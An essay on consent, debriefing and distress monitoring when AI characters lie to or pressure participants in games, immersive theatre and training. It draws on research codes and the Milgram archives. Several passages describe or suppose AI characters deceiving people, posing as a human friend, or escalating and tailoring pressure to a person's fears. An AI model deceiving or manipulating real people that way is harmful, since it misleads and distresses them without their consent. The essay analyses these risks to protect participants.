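# Consent, debriefing and distress monitoring when AI characters deceive or pressure people in games, art and training

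## What counts as deception and pressure by an AI character

An AI character is a role that an AI system plays by improvising speech or action in response to a participant. Most such characters now run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A designer writes instructions about who the character is and what it wants, and the model generates each line during the conversation. *OPEN-THEATRE* (2025), which presents a software toolkit for interactive drama, gives an example in which the player is the detective Conan, in a station waiting room where a typhoon has trapped a group of travellers. The script has one of the travellers, Masako, hand out towels, but if the player asks why she seems nervous, the model makes up a reply that fits her motives and the plot.

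These characters appear in immersive settings, which are games, shows, installations or simulations where people take part in the events instead of only watching them. The participant may be a player, an audience member or a trainee. The operator is the studio, theatre company, trainer or researcher who runs the experience and is responsible for it.

In games, the idea is about twenty years old. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (Melhart, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) cites *Façade*, a 2005 game whose characters respond to whatever the player types. In art, Alexander's *Deep World* (2026) has gallery visitors talk aloud with a literary character whose voice and opinions the artist shapes through layered instructions. In training, a nurse might rehearse a difficult conversation with a simulated relative, or a police recruit with a simulated suspect. An employer may have sent these trainees, so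 they are less free to walk out than players or gallery visitors.

A detective story needs suspects who lie, and a de-escalation course needs characters who shout. An operator therefore has to decide which lies and threats the participant has agreed to, and what to do about the rest.

### Deception about the story, the frame and the counterpart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the most widely accepted definition of a lie as a statement made by someone who does not believe it, with the intention that someone else will believe it. Deception is broader. It means deliberately causing a false belief, whether with a sentence, a stage set or silence. Brandeis University's *Deception in Research* also distinguishes deception, which gives people false information, from incomplete disclosure, which withholds a study's true objectives.

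People disagree about whether a language model believes or intends anything, but an operator's duties do not depend on settling that question. Somebody instructed the model to mislead, or left it free to do so, and the intention can be attributed to that person.

**Deception inside the fiction** occurs when a character lies about something in the story to a person who knows it is a story. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game in which the player questions two AI suspects, up to four questions each, about an offence such as an abusive e-mail sent from a festival's account. The player is told beforehand that one of the two is allowed to lie, and at the end chooses which to shut off. The game then reveals the liar and lets the player review the conversation. At an Italian science festival, players picked correctly in 56.6 per cent of 415 completed sessions,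 slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The suspects fooled many players, but it is hard to see how this wronged any of them, since they had agreed to play a game in which they might be fooled.

**Deception about the frame** misleads a person about whether a fiction has begun or ended, or whether it is fiction at all. In 2007, Swedish Television and a small games company produced *Sanningen om Marika* ("The Truth About Marika"), a drama series joined to an online game about a missing woman. After each episode, a current affairs debate with fake phone calls from viewers presented the disappearance as real. Waern and Denward (2009), in *On the Edge of Reality*, surveyed audience members, most of them active participants. Seventy-seven respondents, 30 per cent by the paper's count, chose the answer "I thought that it was real". Only 24 per cent said they had pretended,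 which was what the designers wanted.

The websites carried pop-up warnings that the production was fictional, but a moderator, staying in character, told a participant who asked about the warning to disregard it. The forum was also full of people writing as though the woman were missing, and newcomers trusted them over the pop-up. Waern and Denward called the effect unethical because it led some people into a mission they took to be serious and then let them down.

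Research has starker cases of deception. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* describes a bystander experiment in which participants thought they were helping to judge whether an immersive studio suited campus parties. Actors among them portrayed the warning signs of a sexual assault, and the participants had no reason to think they were in a fiction.

**Deception about the counterpart** misleads a person about whether a human or a machine runs a character, or about whose interests the character serves. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) ran text-chat games in which participants had to tell a real friend from an impostor. The participants were 20 friends of one of the researchers, and they believed every player was human. In two of the three rounds, one player was a language model drawing on ten years of the researcher's messages. Before revealing this, the team asked whether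 any player might have been an AI, and 14 of the 20 reported no suspicion. That figure is rough because the question was leading and asked after the fact. A character can also mislead people about whose interests it serves without impersonating anyone, as a friendly innkeeper in a game does if the instructions behind the friendliness are to sell upgrades. Hecktor and Krampe (2025), in *Towards Ethical Guidelines for Videogame Character Creation with GenAI*, hold that players must know if and when they face an AI system rather than another player or a scripted character.

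### Why consent to a story stops at the story

Um (2024) argues in *Honesty in Human Subject Research* that people have a right not to be deceived and can waive it in one domain while keeping it in every other. Um gives the example of poker players, who accept bluffing but do not thereby accept an opponent hiding an extra card up a sleeve, although both are ways of misleading people about cards. By that argument, a person who agrees to meet lying characters has waived the right only with respect to the plot.

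The chat experiment shows that consent to one deception can fail to cover another that looks almost identical from the outside. Everyone in it agreed that some player would pretend to be somebody else, since impersonation was the whole game, but nobody agreed that a machine would do it.

The principle also has a practical basis, because people who know they are in a story can discount what a character tells them and know that they may stop. Deception about the frame removes both protections. One respondent to the *Marika* survey complained that many people had spent time and money trying to find the missing woman, and asked whether the producers would compensate them. Deception about the counterpart causes a different harm, because people decide what to confide based on who they think is listening.

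Signing up for a show that advertises blurred boundaries does not necessarily mean agreeing to be confused about what is fiction. Many experienced role-players read the *Marika* slogan, "pretend that it is real", as an ordinary game rule, and some found it reassuring. They could enjoy the blur because they already knew where the boundary lay. Participants who had missed the rule did not have that benefit, and an operator reading the forum would have struggled to identify them, since someone pretending well writes much the same thing as someone who believes it.

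### Pressure

Pressure is the use of commands, threats, insults, guilt or persistence to make a participant do something or feel afraid. It doesn't require saying anything false. For example, a prison guard in a game might truthfully tell the player that the cell door stays shut until the player signs a confession, then stand close and repeat it every thirty seconds. The player may be shaking despite believing nothing false. A game can also apply pressure without words. *Nevermind*, a horror game that Melhart and colleagues describe, adds dangers as the player's stress rises.

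*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, manipulation and coercion, which helps to show where pressure fits. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the listener can examine. Manipulation, which includes deception, bypasses the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices. Pressure inside a fiction usually falls short of coercion, since the participant can take off the headset or ask to leave. It moves closer to coercion when the exit is hard to find, an employer is watching, or the participant is no longer sure that leaving is allowed. In that last case, pressure and deception about the frame make each other worse. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s combined pressure and deception, with an authority figure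 ordering people to give electric shocks that they wrongly believed were real.

In a hypothetical show, a visitor buys a ticket for a 60-minute performance set in a police state and arrives with a friend. Staff take them to separate rooms. The visitor's interrogator is an AI character with a voice and a face on a screen. Half an hour in, the character says the friend has informed on the visitor, though the friend has said nothing. It then offers leniency in exchange for a name.

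The interrogator's false claim that the friend gave way next door is deception inside the fiction if the visitor knew that characters in the show might lie. It is a borderline case, because the friend is a real person and the visitor may leave thinking the claim was true. If the interrogator added that the show finished ten minutes ago and the questions are now genuine, that would be deception about the frame. If the publicity let the visitor assume that an actor was speaking through the screen, that is deception about the counterpart. If the interrogator repeats its offer eight times, louder each time, that is pressure, even if the claim about the friend were true.

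### Consent, debriefing and monitoring

Informed consent means that people take part voluntarily and with adequate information. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* derives this requirement from respect for persons. Deception makes it hard to inform people fully, because a visitor who is told exactly which lie is coming will not believe it.

The usual solution to this is authorised deception, in which people learn beforehand that someone will mislead them, though not how, and agree to it. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, called it "second order consent". Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, drafted a sample form telling volunteers that the researchers have misdescribed certain aspects of the study, that an independent committee has found the major risks accurately stated, and that an explanation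 will follow. Um thinks this warning is too general and would name the domain of the deception. For the interrogation show, the warning might state that characters may lie to participants about the plot and about what their friend does in the other room, but that nobody will lie about whether the show is over or whether they are talking to a machine. A similar notice can cover pressure. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, a study of debriefing after experiments on social exclusion, recommends telling people that they may have unpleasant experiences, even where the researchers cannot say which.

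Debriefing is what participants are told and offered afterwards. One part, dehoaxing, corrects false beliefs, such as a visitor's belief that the friend informed on them. Akbulut and colleagues ended their experiments with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood. The other part, desensitising, deals with distress and self-blame. Dehoaxing can add to both, because a visitor who named the friend in return may feel worse on learning that the friend kept quiet. However careful the debriefing is, it comes too late for anyone to refuse. Miller and colleagues compare it to paying damages, which does not cancel the infringement of a right.

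Distress monitoring means watching for signs that the experience is harming a participant, both during and after the session, with a rule for when to stop. The method can be simple. BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* suggests asking people at regular intervals to rate how they feel from 1 to 10. The stopping rule matters as much as the monitoring. In the chat experiment, a facilitator followed every session involving the AI and could halt it, but the grounds for halting were leaks of personal information, not a participant's distress.

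### What an AI adds to an actor or a script

A scripted character in an ordinary video game says only lines that someone wrote and could have checked. With an AI character, the operator approves instructions before the model generates the lines. *RogueAI* leaves even the timing of each lie to the model, because its instructions permit the guilty suspect to lie without requiring it. In an extension of the game, a separate AI narrator invents the scenario and fixes what the suspect will lie about. The designers of the interrogation show may have approved the lie about the friend, but not whatever the model says when the visitor replies that the friend has recently attempted suicide.

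Actors also improvise, and no theatre director approves every word, but an actor can hear that reply and stop the scene. Some AI comedy still keeps a performer in that position. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of live comedy systems, mentions a 2017 Toronto production in which actors read out lines from a language model. An actor can choose not to read out a vicious line, but a visitor alone with a screen receives it as generated.

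An AI character can also adapt to one person's weak points. *Nevermind* does this with a single signal, adding danger as the player's stress rises, when a considerate actor might ease off. A language model can use far more information, including everything the participant has said and any records the operator supplies. The system in the chat experiment searched an archive of 434,085 messages and pulled 50 relevant passages into each prompt. It used the archive to imitate the archive's owner, but an interrogator could use the same method to look up a visitor's fears. It is uncertain how much such tailoring adds to a character's influence. Akbulut and colleagues report that earlier studies of personalised persuasion conflict, with one finding a significant advantage for messages fitted to a person's psychology and another finding only small effects.

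AI characters are also easier to scale than human performers. When the chat experiment ran two games at once, the human researcher kept both windows open and answered each in turn, while a separate copy of the AI served each game. An AI operator can add interrogation rooms with only more computing, whereas a theatre needs another actor for each one. A badly judged instruction to the AI therefore affects every visitor at once, while an actor's bad judgement affects only a few. Operators may also be tempted to have no human watching, which is normal for games played at home.

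Each of these traits existed before AI characters, but the combination is new. Actors improvise and read their audience, and scripts run unattended in a million homes. An AI character can respond as an actor does, at the scale of a script, with no human performer present.

A company that uses a model to conduct an interrogation is still responsible for choosing to stage it. Melhart and colleagues advise examining what is ethically wrong with a game's design before considering the role of its AI. In 2007, *Marika* misled its audience about whether its story was fiction, using actors, moderators and a television studio rather than AI.

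## Research codes and the arguments behind them

Psychologists in the United States have had a published code for research with human participants since 1973, but immersive entertainment has no equally established code. An article in No Proscenium, an online magazine about immersive shows, urges producers to seek informed consent but notes that nothing obliges them to. An operator who wants detailed rules about misleading people will find most of them in research ethics. The ones based on what anyone owes a person they mislead have a stronger claim to apply to a show than the ones based on the needs of science.

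### What the codes require

A US national commission published the Belmont Report in 1979, and American research rules still build on it. The report (*Read the Belmont Report*, US Department of Health and Human Services) sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and trying to do good. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits.

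The commission discussed incomplete disclosure but not outright lying. It accepted incomplete disclosure on three conditions: the study's goals truly require it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers have an adequate plan for debriefing people where appropriate and for sharing the results. Researchers may never hide a risk to win someone's cooperation, and they must answer direct questions about the research truthfully. The commission also told them to distinguish cases where disclosure would ruin a study from cases where it would only be inconvenient.

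Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code, which Miller and colleagues quote, covers deception. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's significant prospective value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data. Standard 8.08 adds that psychologists must correct any misconceptions they know participants have, and take reasonable steps to minimise harm once they learn that a procedure has caused it.

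The association is revising this code. The December 2024 draft, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), would require an explanation immediately after data collection at the latest. It would also require psychologists to correct the misconceptions that participants express, a narrower duty than correcting those psychologists know about, so participants who don't mention a false belief might leave still holding it. The programme for the association's August 2026 convention, APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, still listed a session on the current draft.

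The Common Rule governs research that a US federal department conducts, supports or regulates. Section 116(f) lets an institutional review board (an ethics board) waive or alter the usual consent requirements. The study must carry no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the change, and the change must not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must give participants the relevant facts afterwards. Researchers who use identifiable private information must also show that the work would be impracticable without the identifiers. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.

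A second route avoids most of this review. The federal regulation exempts certain "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree to them beforehand. These must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have significant lasting ill effects; playing an online game is one example. If the researchers mislead people about the nature or purposes of the study, the exemption applies only when participants have agreed in advance to be unaware or misled, which is a form of authorised deception. A university could probably run the detective game *RogueAI* under this exemption. The interrogation show would be harder to exempt, because the investigator must have no reason to think that participants will find the experience offensive or embarrassing, and many people would be embarrassed to have betrayed a friend under questioning.

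The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* allows deception only when it is essential to the results, the research has strong scientific merit, and the researchers have a plan to manage risk and relieve harm. Under its central test, deception is inappropriate if participants respond with discomfort, anger or objections when they learn the truth.

A researcher needs to predict that reaction before deceiving anyone. Athabasca University's *Principle E* describes one method, in which researchers explain the whole study, including the deception, to people who will not take part and ask whether they would have agreed to. If more than perhaps 5 per cent refuse, the study should not go ahead in that form. The producers of the interrogation show could easily try this by describing the whole evening, including the lie about the friend, to a hundred people who will not attend.

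Um doubts that such forecasts settle much, because consent is asked of one person, who may refuse for reasons that others find silly. If a participant turns out to mind a deception that most people would shrug off, the researcher cannot defend it by saying that the estimate was reasonable. Producers can therefore use a poll of outsiders to learn that a scene is a bad idea, but not as a substitute for the visitor's own consent.

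### How much the interrogation show could disclose

Miller and colleagues object that a study can meet all the APA's conditions without telling participants that it uses deception, though some people might refuse to take part for that reason alone. With authorised deception, researchers disclose the use of deception beforehand, so those people can refuse.

Miller and colleagues review two experiments that found no support for the worry that people who expect a lie will behave differently. In 1974, Holmes and Bennett told psychology students to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks, which never came. Students who had heard beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception did not differ from the others in reported anxiety, pulse or breathing. In 1986, Wiener and Erker had 68 students read transcripts from a real rape trial and misinformed some of them about the verdict.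 Half the students had received a consent form warning that they might be "purposefully misinformed", and the warning did not change how they attributed responsibility.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The warning about shocks mentioned only that a few experiments involve deception, and Miller and colleagues concede that psychology students may expect to be deceived even without a warning. The students also had nobody to cross-examine, whereas a visitor who expects an AI interrogator to lie can spend the half hour trying to catch it lying.

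Warnings might also put people off. In one clinical study, researchers told patients that they were withholding details of the study's purpose and saw no substantial effect on enrolment. Miller and colleagues add that if a warning did drive people away, this would suggest that they did not want to be deceived, which counts against deceiving them without warning. The same argument applies to a theatre that loses ticket sales by printing an honest warning, because it had been relying on those customers not knowing what the show involved.

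Consent wording can also understate the deception. Researchers studying the stimulant dexamfetamine told volunteers that some information "may be inaccurate", although they planned to tell some people that they were taking the drug when they were taking a placebo, and others the reverse. Miller and colleagues call that wording at best an understatement. A theatre poster that says "nothing is as it seems" has the same fault, because readers can't tell whether it refers to the plot or to their own friend.

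The producers of the interrogation show could disclose a good deal without ruining the scene. A notice that characters lie would barely affect it, because audiences expect the police in a police state to lie. A notice that characters may lie about the visitor's friend would affect it more, because the visitor would have a reason to doubt what they say about the friend. But that doubt could make a good scene, as it does in *RogueAI*, whose players know that one of the suspects may lie.

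Um goes further and suggests what he calls disjunctive informing. A researcher comparing a drug with a placebo can tell participants that the pill is either medicine or sugar, which is true but doesn't reveal which one they are taking. Similarly, the show could tell visitors that the interrogator may claim the friend has talked, and that the claim may be true or false. This is honest only if both outcomes are possible. The theatre would have to let the friend answer questions next door, and the character would sometimes have to report a real betrayal. That might be harsher than the original show, because after a real betrayal the theatre could not tell the visitor in the debriefing that the friend had kept quiet.

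The scene would stop working if the notice revealed that the friend will say nothing, so the producers can reasonably withhold that fact. The same reason doesn't justify the claim that the show ended ten minutes ago, because the interrogation would still work without it. The producers would lose an effective trick, but the commission distinguishes between ruining a study and inconveniencing the investigator, and this loss would only be an inconvenience.

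With an AI character, anyone who gives such a notice is also making a promise about lines that nobody has written yet. If the theatre tells visitors that no character will lie about whether the show is over, it has to constrain the model accordingly and test it with people who ask. Some visitors will ask whether this is real because they are playing along, and others because they are frightened. A truthful answer briefly spoils the mood for those playing along, but a false one could leave a frightened visitor believing that they are in custody.

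Some people prefer not to know the details in advance. No Proscenium describes a 2018 play, *One Last Thing Before You Go*, whose publicity linked to two optional spoiler pages, one for the physical elements and one for the emotional ones. Skipping such pages is a real choice, unlike simply not knowing, provided the main description has already told everyone what kind of show to expect.

### Debriefing and the consent it cannot supply

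Um quotes four purposes of debriefing from a 2013 paper by Sommers and Miller. Two are dehoaxing and desensitising. Another is for researchers to justify the deception, which makes them answerable to the people they deceived. The last is to let participants withdraw their data, which restores some of the autonomy that the deception took from them.

After the interrogation show, the visitor should preferably learn the truth with the friend in the room, though that may not relieve the shame of having given a name. According to the British code, an explanation may not be enough, and researchers who have put someone in a bad mood should induce a good one before that person leaves.

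Deception is more awkward to justify in a theatre than in a laboratory, because the theatre lied to make a better scene, and a visitor is entitled to find that reason inadequate. The equivalent of withdrawing data from a study would be a right to have the recording and transcript deleted. This right matters more with an AI character than with an actor, because the system may have kept every word.

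Um objects that debriefing comes too late for participants to refuse. They can still understand the deception, forgive it or put up with it, but none of these is consent. Um compares this to taking someone's money, which is borrowing with permission and stealing without it. Asking for forgiveness later does not turn stealing into borrowing. An apology planned before the experiment began is also not very sincere, and extra payment can make things worse by treating a wrong as something with a price.

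A defender of debriefing can reply that nobody should have expected it to replace consent. Debriefing corrects false beliefs and identifies people who are upset, and Um accepts that researchers should talk to participants afterwards. This reply is sound, but participants still haven't given permission for the original deception.

Another reply is that most participants, once told of the deception, say they would take part again. Um mentions a 1989 study of disguised alcohol questionnaires as an example of the evidence researchers offer for this. Miller and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that learning of a deception distresses at least some participants. Both can be true, and the majority's approval does not help the other participants. Psychologists have argued about how much such approval matters since Diana Baumrind and Stanley Milgram clashed over the obedience experiments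 in 1964.

The best reply is that some research is valuable enough to override the right not to be deceived. Um allows for this, giving the example of an urgently needed new medicine. It is hard to think of a theatrical effect that would qualify. An operator therefore has more reason than a scientist to get permission beforehand, and should not count on a good debriefing to make up for skipping it.

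### Codes for virtual reality

*Real Virtuality* (2016), by the philosophers Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger, deals with a setting closer to games and immersive shows. It argues that virtual environments can influence how people behave after they leave, partly because a headset can make someone feel they own a virtual body. Madary and Metzinger would rule out any virtual reality experiment that researchers can foresee causing serious or lasting harm. They want consent forms to state that immersion can have lasting effects on behaviour and that some risks may still be unknown. Their recommendations also cover people who use the technology at home.

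In *The Ethics of Realism in Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2020), Slater and colleagues look ahead to what they call superrealism, where people can no longer tell virtual things from real ones. They are also concerned with what happens when someone returns to ordinary life after an intense virtual experience.

Both are proposals by researchers, and neither binds a studio. Their concern about realism still applies without a headset. In the interrogation show, the room and the friend next door are real, and the character can answer whatever the visitor says. With more of these realistic cues, people have fewer ways to remind themselves that they are in a story, so they depend more on what the operator told them at the start. The advice about unknown risks also suits AI characters. A theatre that has run its interrogator for a month does not know how visitors feel after a year, and it can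 say so on the consent form.

### Whether the rules reach entertainment and training

Research codes permit deception for the sake of knowledge. The APA weighs the deception against the study's prospective value, and the British code requires scientific merit. An evening at the theatre does not produce that kind of knowledge, so the codes, if applied literally to entertainment, would forbid every lie in a murder mystery. That would be absurd, because the audience of a murder mystery expects characters to lie, while a volunteer for a memory study has no reason to expect deception.

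Audiences also seek out feelings that a laboratory should not impose on anyone without warning. No Proscenium describes role-players known as "bleedhunters", who try to get as much drama as possible from an event, and visitors to extreme haunted houses who want to be pushed past their limits. Some of them give blanket consent to whatever the production has planned. The Belmont Report gives them some support, since it considers it disrespectful to obstruct people's considered choices unless those choices clearly harm others. These visitors also benefit from the experience themselves, whereas research participants, as Miller and colleagues note, put up with deception for the good of science and society.

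On the other hand, people can judge only what they know about. No Proscenium describes a rare kind of live role-playing game known as "Surprise! You're Hitler!", in which a player discovers partway through that their character is someone they would never have agreed to play. Such games are mostly unpopular, especially with the player who gets the surprise. According to the article, players who knew beforehand that the game dealt with Nazi Germany would be less likely to object. This is one practitioner's account, not a survey, but it suggests that players who enjoy surprises still want to choose what kind.

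Waivers do not solve the problem. Visitors often sign them while others queue behind, and the Belmont Report warns that presenting information too quickly can impair a person's ability to choose. The wording may also mislead. No Proscenium describes a hypothetical waiver that mentions nudity and, separately, touching by an actor. A visitor might accept both without realising that a naked actor will kiss them.

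If researchers need permission to mislead people even when a discovery is at stake, a company selling tickets has a weaker excuse for doing so without permission, because its work lacks scientific value.

These arguments are easier to reconcile if the rules are considered separately. The requirements about scientific value and the lack of honest alternatives are mostly irrelevant when a character lies inside a fiction that the audience has knowingly entered. The rules based on respect for persons apply much better. An operator should not hide a risk to sell a ticket, and should answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks what is going on. When the deception concerns the frame or the counterpart, the audience has not agreed to it, so the operator needs the sort of justification that a researcher would need, and a better scare is not enough.

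The APA's rule on distress also seems less restrictive for horror on this reading. It forbids deceiving people about research that will cause severe distress. A visitor who knows that the interrogator will shout, threaten and use guilt has not been deceived about that treatment, even if the plot is full of lies.

Training is different because the participant is supposed to benefit. Miller and colleagues observe that people usually justify everyday deception as good for the person deceived, and a police instructor can justify a simulated suspect's lie about having a knife in the same way. But consent to training is weaker. The Belmont commission thought that unjustifiable pressure usually arises when someone in authority urges a course of action, especially where sanctions are possible, and compulsory training fits that description. For research, the APA code requires psychologists to protect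 students and subordinates from adverse consequences if they decline, and to offer an equitable alternative when taking part is a course requirement. A training school could adopt both rules without weakening the exercise for those who stay.

A training program could also have different people do the deceiving and the grading. Miller and colleagues discuss a pain experiment on 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome, conducted by the gastroenterologist they normally consulted. The women were told they were receiving proven drugs when some of the treatments were placebos. Miller and colleagues see no reason why another clinician could not have performed the procedure. An instructor who scripts an AI character's lies and then grades the trainee's reaction has a similar double role, and trainees may afterwards wonder which of the instructor's other statements were part of an exercise.

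### When a studio's testing becomes research

Studios routinely test their characters on people, and some of that testing looks just like an experiment. Suppose the theatre runs two versions of its interrogator, one that repeats the offer of leniency three times and one that repeats it eight times, and counts how many visitors give a name. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Visitors have the same experience whatever the theatre's purpose, but the comparison probably falls outside this definition if the theatre only wants to know which version to keep, and is research if the theatre set out to learn how people in general respond to repeated demands from a machine.

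The definition depends on what the investigation was designed to do, so it is harder to classify a studio that gathers figures for its own use and decides a year later to publish them. Even clear-cut research falls under the regulation only if a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates it. The regulation would usually not cover a privately funded studio working alone, but it would cover a university laboratory that used a federal grant to analyse the studio's identifiable recordings. The laboratory would normally need either an ethics board's approval or an exemption. Other laws may still apply to the studio.

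The Belmont commission took a broader view, holding that an activity with any element of research should undergo review. The studio's psychologists may also have their own duties. Under APA's 2024 draft, psychologists who do research independently of any institution or funder would have to meet standards comparable to those of board-approved studies. Where no regulator has oversight, they would also have to develop procedures to monitor and minimise the risk of harm. If the association adopts that wording, a psychologist at a games company who studies its interrogator will need a plan for spotting distressed players, even if no ethics board reviews the study.

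## What the archives of the Milgram and Stanford prison studies show

Pacific Standard's *Electric Schlock* recounts that the 1973 code for American psychologists effectively banned the kind of deception Stanley Milgram had used at Yale University a decade earlier. Milgram maintained that he had debriefed his participants carefully, and for about thirty years most of his critics assumed that he had. Researchers can now check his account of how he treated participants against his papers, which became available in the mid-1990s and include session tapes, staff instructions and participants' comments.

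### The procedure

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram reported that forty men came to a Yale laboratory for what they believed was a study of memory. Each met an experimenter in a grey coat and a mild-mannered man posing as another volunteer, both of whom worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real participant the "teacher" and the other man the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and sat the teacher at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The teacher read out a memory test and had to give a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The learner received no shocks, but he pounded on the wall at 300 volts and made no sound after 315 volts.

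If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four prods in a fixed order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". If he still refused, the session ended. Twenty-six of the 40 teachers went to 450 volts. Psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about one person in a hundred would.

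Many of the men sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen laughed nervously, and three had what Milgram called uncontrollable seizures, one so violent that the staff stopped the session.

Milgram's participants had not agreed to take part in a fiction, so he was deceiving them about whether the situation was real. He ran 23 versions of the experiment with 780 participants between August 1961 and May 1962. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 comparable versions and found that 43.6 per cent of participants reached the last switch, well below the famous 65 per cent.

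### Baumrind's objection and Milgram's reply

In 1964 the psychologist Diana Baumrind published the most influential ethical criticism of the study. She was appalled by the distress it had caused and doubted that anything done afterwards could remove that distress. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, adds that she saw no merit in the research to weigh against the distress.

Milgram replied that he had not expected such extreme tension, so Baumrind had confused the experiment's outcome with its procedure. He called the stress "momentary excitement". He also had survey figures from participants. Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* reports that 43 per cent were very glad to have taken part and 40 per cent were glad (84 per cent in total, because of rounding), while 1.3 per cent were sorry or very sorry.

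The archive contradicts the claim that the tension was unexpected. In January 1961, months before the official sessions began, Milgram told his eventual funder, the National Science Foundation, that the procedure would probably cause "extreme tension". He described a participant in a pilot study pulling his own hair.

Russell also describes a form releasing Yale from legal claims, which participants signed just before they started. Staff instructions told the experimenter to produce the form while apologising for having forgotten to pay them, and to call it standard for a project that was "not dangerous". Milgram appears to have planned the apology as a distraction. He wrote privately that the form's purpose was "to protect us against legal claims".

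Several participants, including the Yale professor Herbert Winer, warned Milgram that he was putting people under strain without medical screening, but he never introduced it. One participant later told Milgram about having a mild heart attack after taking part, though nobody can say whether the experiment contributed to it.

### What most participants learned afterwards

Milgram wrote in his 1963 article that after each session the staff arranged "a friendly reconciliation" between teacher and learner and tried to reduce any tension. He called this a "dehoax", which implies that participants learned the truth. Gina Perry, a journalist and psychologist, spent four years studying the archive and interviewing former participants for her book *Behind the Shock Machine*. Brannigan (2013), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reports her finding that around 600 people, everyone in the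 first 18 versions, left believing they had given a man real shocks. The sample sizes listed by Haslam and colleagues add up to 620 people in those versions, or 79 per cent of all participants. Milgram's research assistant Alan Elms confirmed that most people did not learn in the immediate debriefing that the shocks were fake.

Most participants heard a second false story instead. The staff told them that the alarming labels on the machine applied to mice and small rats, so the learner had suffered less than he seemed to, and that their own behaviour was normal. According to Perry, this took about two minutes and left no chance for questions, and the experimenter sometimes skipped it. The staff were trying to desensitise participants without dehoaxing them, and for some people this failed. One man checked the newspaper's death notices in case he had killed the learner, and another spent the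 night in a cold sweat with the same fear.

Milgram was afraid that word would spread around New Haven and spoil later sessions. People who run a show with a secret twist have a similar reason to keep quiet, but they can tell visitors the truth and ask them not to give it away.

The full explanation came by post, and accounts differ on how long participants waited for it. Discover says a few weeks, and Brannigan says a year. *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments* (Griggs and Whitehead, 2015) dates the mailing to July 1962, which explains much of the difference. The wait ranged from eleven months for people who took part in the first week, in August 1961, to less than two months for those in the last week. But Milgram debriefed people honestly in the final versions, so those with the shortest wait already knew the truth. According to Pacific Standard, some participants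 apparently never learned it.

At Yale's insistence, Milgram also hired a psychiatrist, who interviewed some participants about nine months after the experiments ended. Brannigan reports that 120 people were invited and 32 came, or 4 per cent of the 780 participants. A Macmillan psychology textbook gives the number interviewed as 40 and repeats Milgram's assurance that none of them appeared to be suffering after-effects.

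The psychologist Ian Nicholson also used the archive for his 2011 article "Torture at Yale", which Griggs and Whitehead summarise. He concluded from participants' written comments that Milgram had deliberately misrepresented the debriefing in print, probably to protect his credibility and the future of the research. The motive is an inference, but Milgram's later wording supports it. In his 1974 book, Milgram wrote that every participant at least learned that the victim had not received "dangerous" shocks. Readers naturally took this to mean that participants had learned there were no shocks at all.

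One version of Milgram's experiment, which he never published, resembles the interrogation show. Twenty participants each brought a friend, neighbour or relative, and Milgram secretly coached the person in the chair to protest. Only three of the 20 teachers went to the end. One teacher shouted at the experimenter for pressing him to hurt his own son. After another man had obeyed, Milgram suggested telling the man's friend that the man had known all along that the shocks were fake. This might have saved the friendship, but only by deceiving the friend as well. Staff at the interrogation show will face the same temptation whenever a visitor gives up a friend's name, so the theatre should rule out comforting lies in advance.

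### An actor who left the script

Milgram presented the four prods as a fixed sequence, but on the tapes the experimenter, a biology teacher named John Williams, often departed from it. In the version with women as participants, he prompted one woman 26 times and others 14, 11 and 9 times. Another woman sat idle for half an hour before she gave in and continued, and he brought her a cup of coffee during that time. In an earlier version, he sometimes left the room and came back to report that the learner was willing to go on. Milgram watched some of the sessions through a one-way mirror and seems to have allowed the improvising.

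Griggs and Whitehead quote Russell's earlier judgement that Williams invented more coercive prods to get the result he sensed his boss wanted. An AI character told to get a name out of a visitor might do something similar. The theatre can use software to limit how often the character repeats a demand, which would be more reliable than asking the model to be reasonable.

David Kaposi, a psychologist and psychotherapist, listened to 140 of the taped sessions and found that Williams was usually more polite than these cases suggest. He describes the results in The Open University's *'Please continue'*. Williams used that phrase almost three times as often as the other three prods combined, and it almost always worked. Participants tended to leave when he tried to argue or when they found him rude. Kaposi's findings are compatible with the cases above, since 26 polite requests can wear someone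 down without any of them being a threat. A monitoring system that detected only shouting and insults would have missed most of the pressure that worked.

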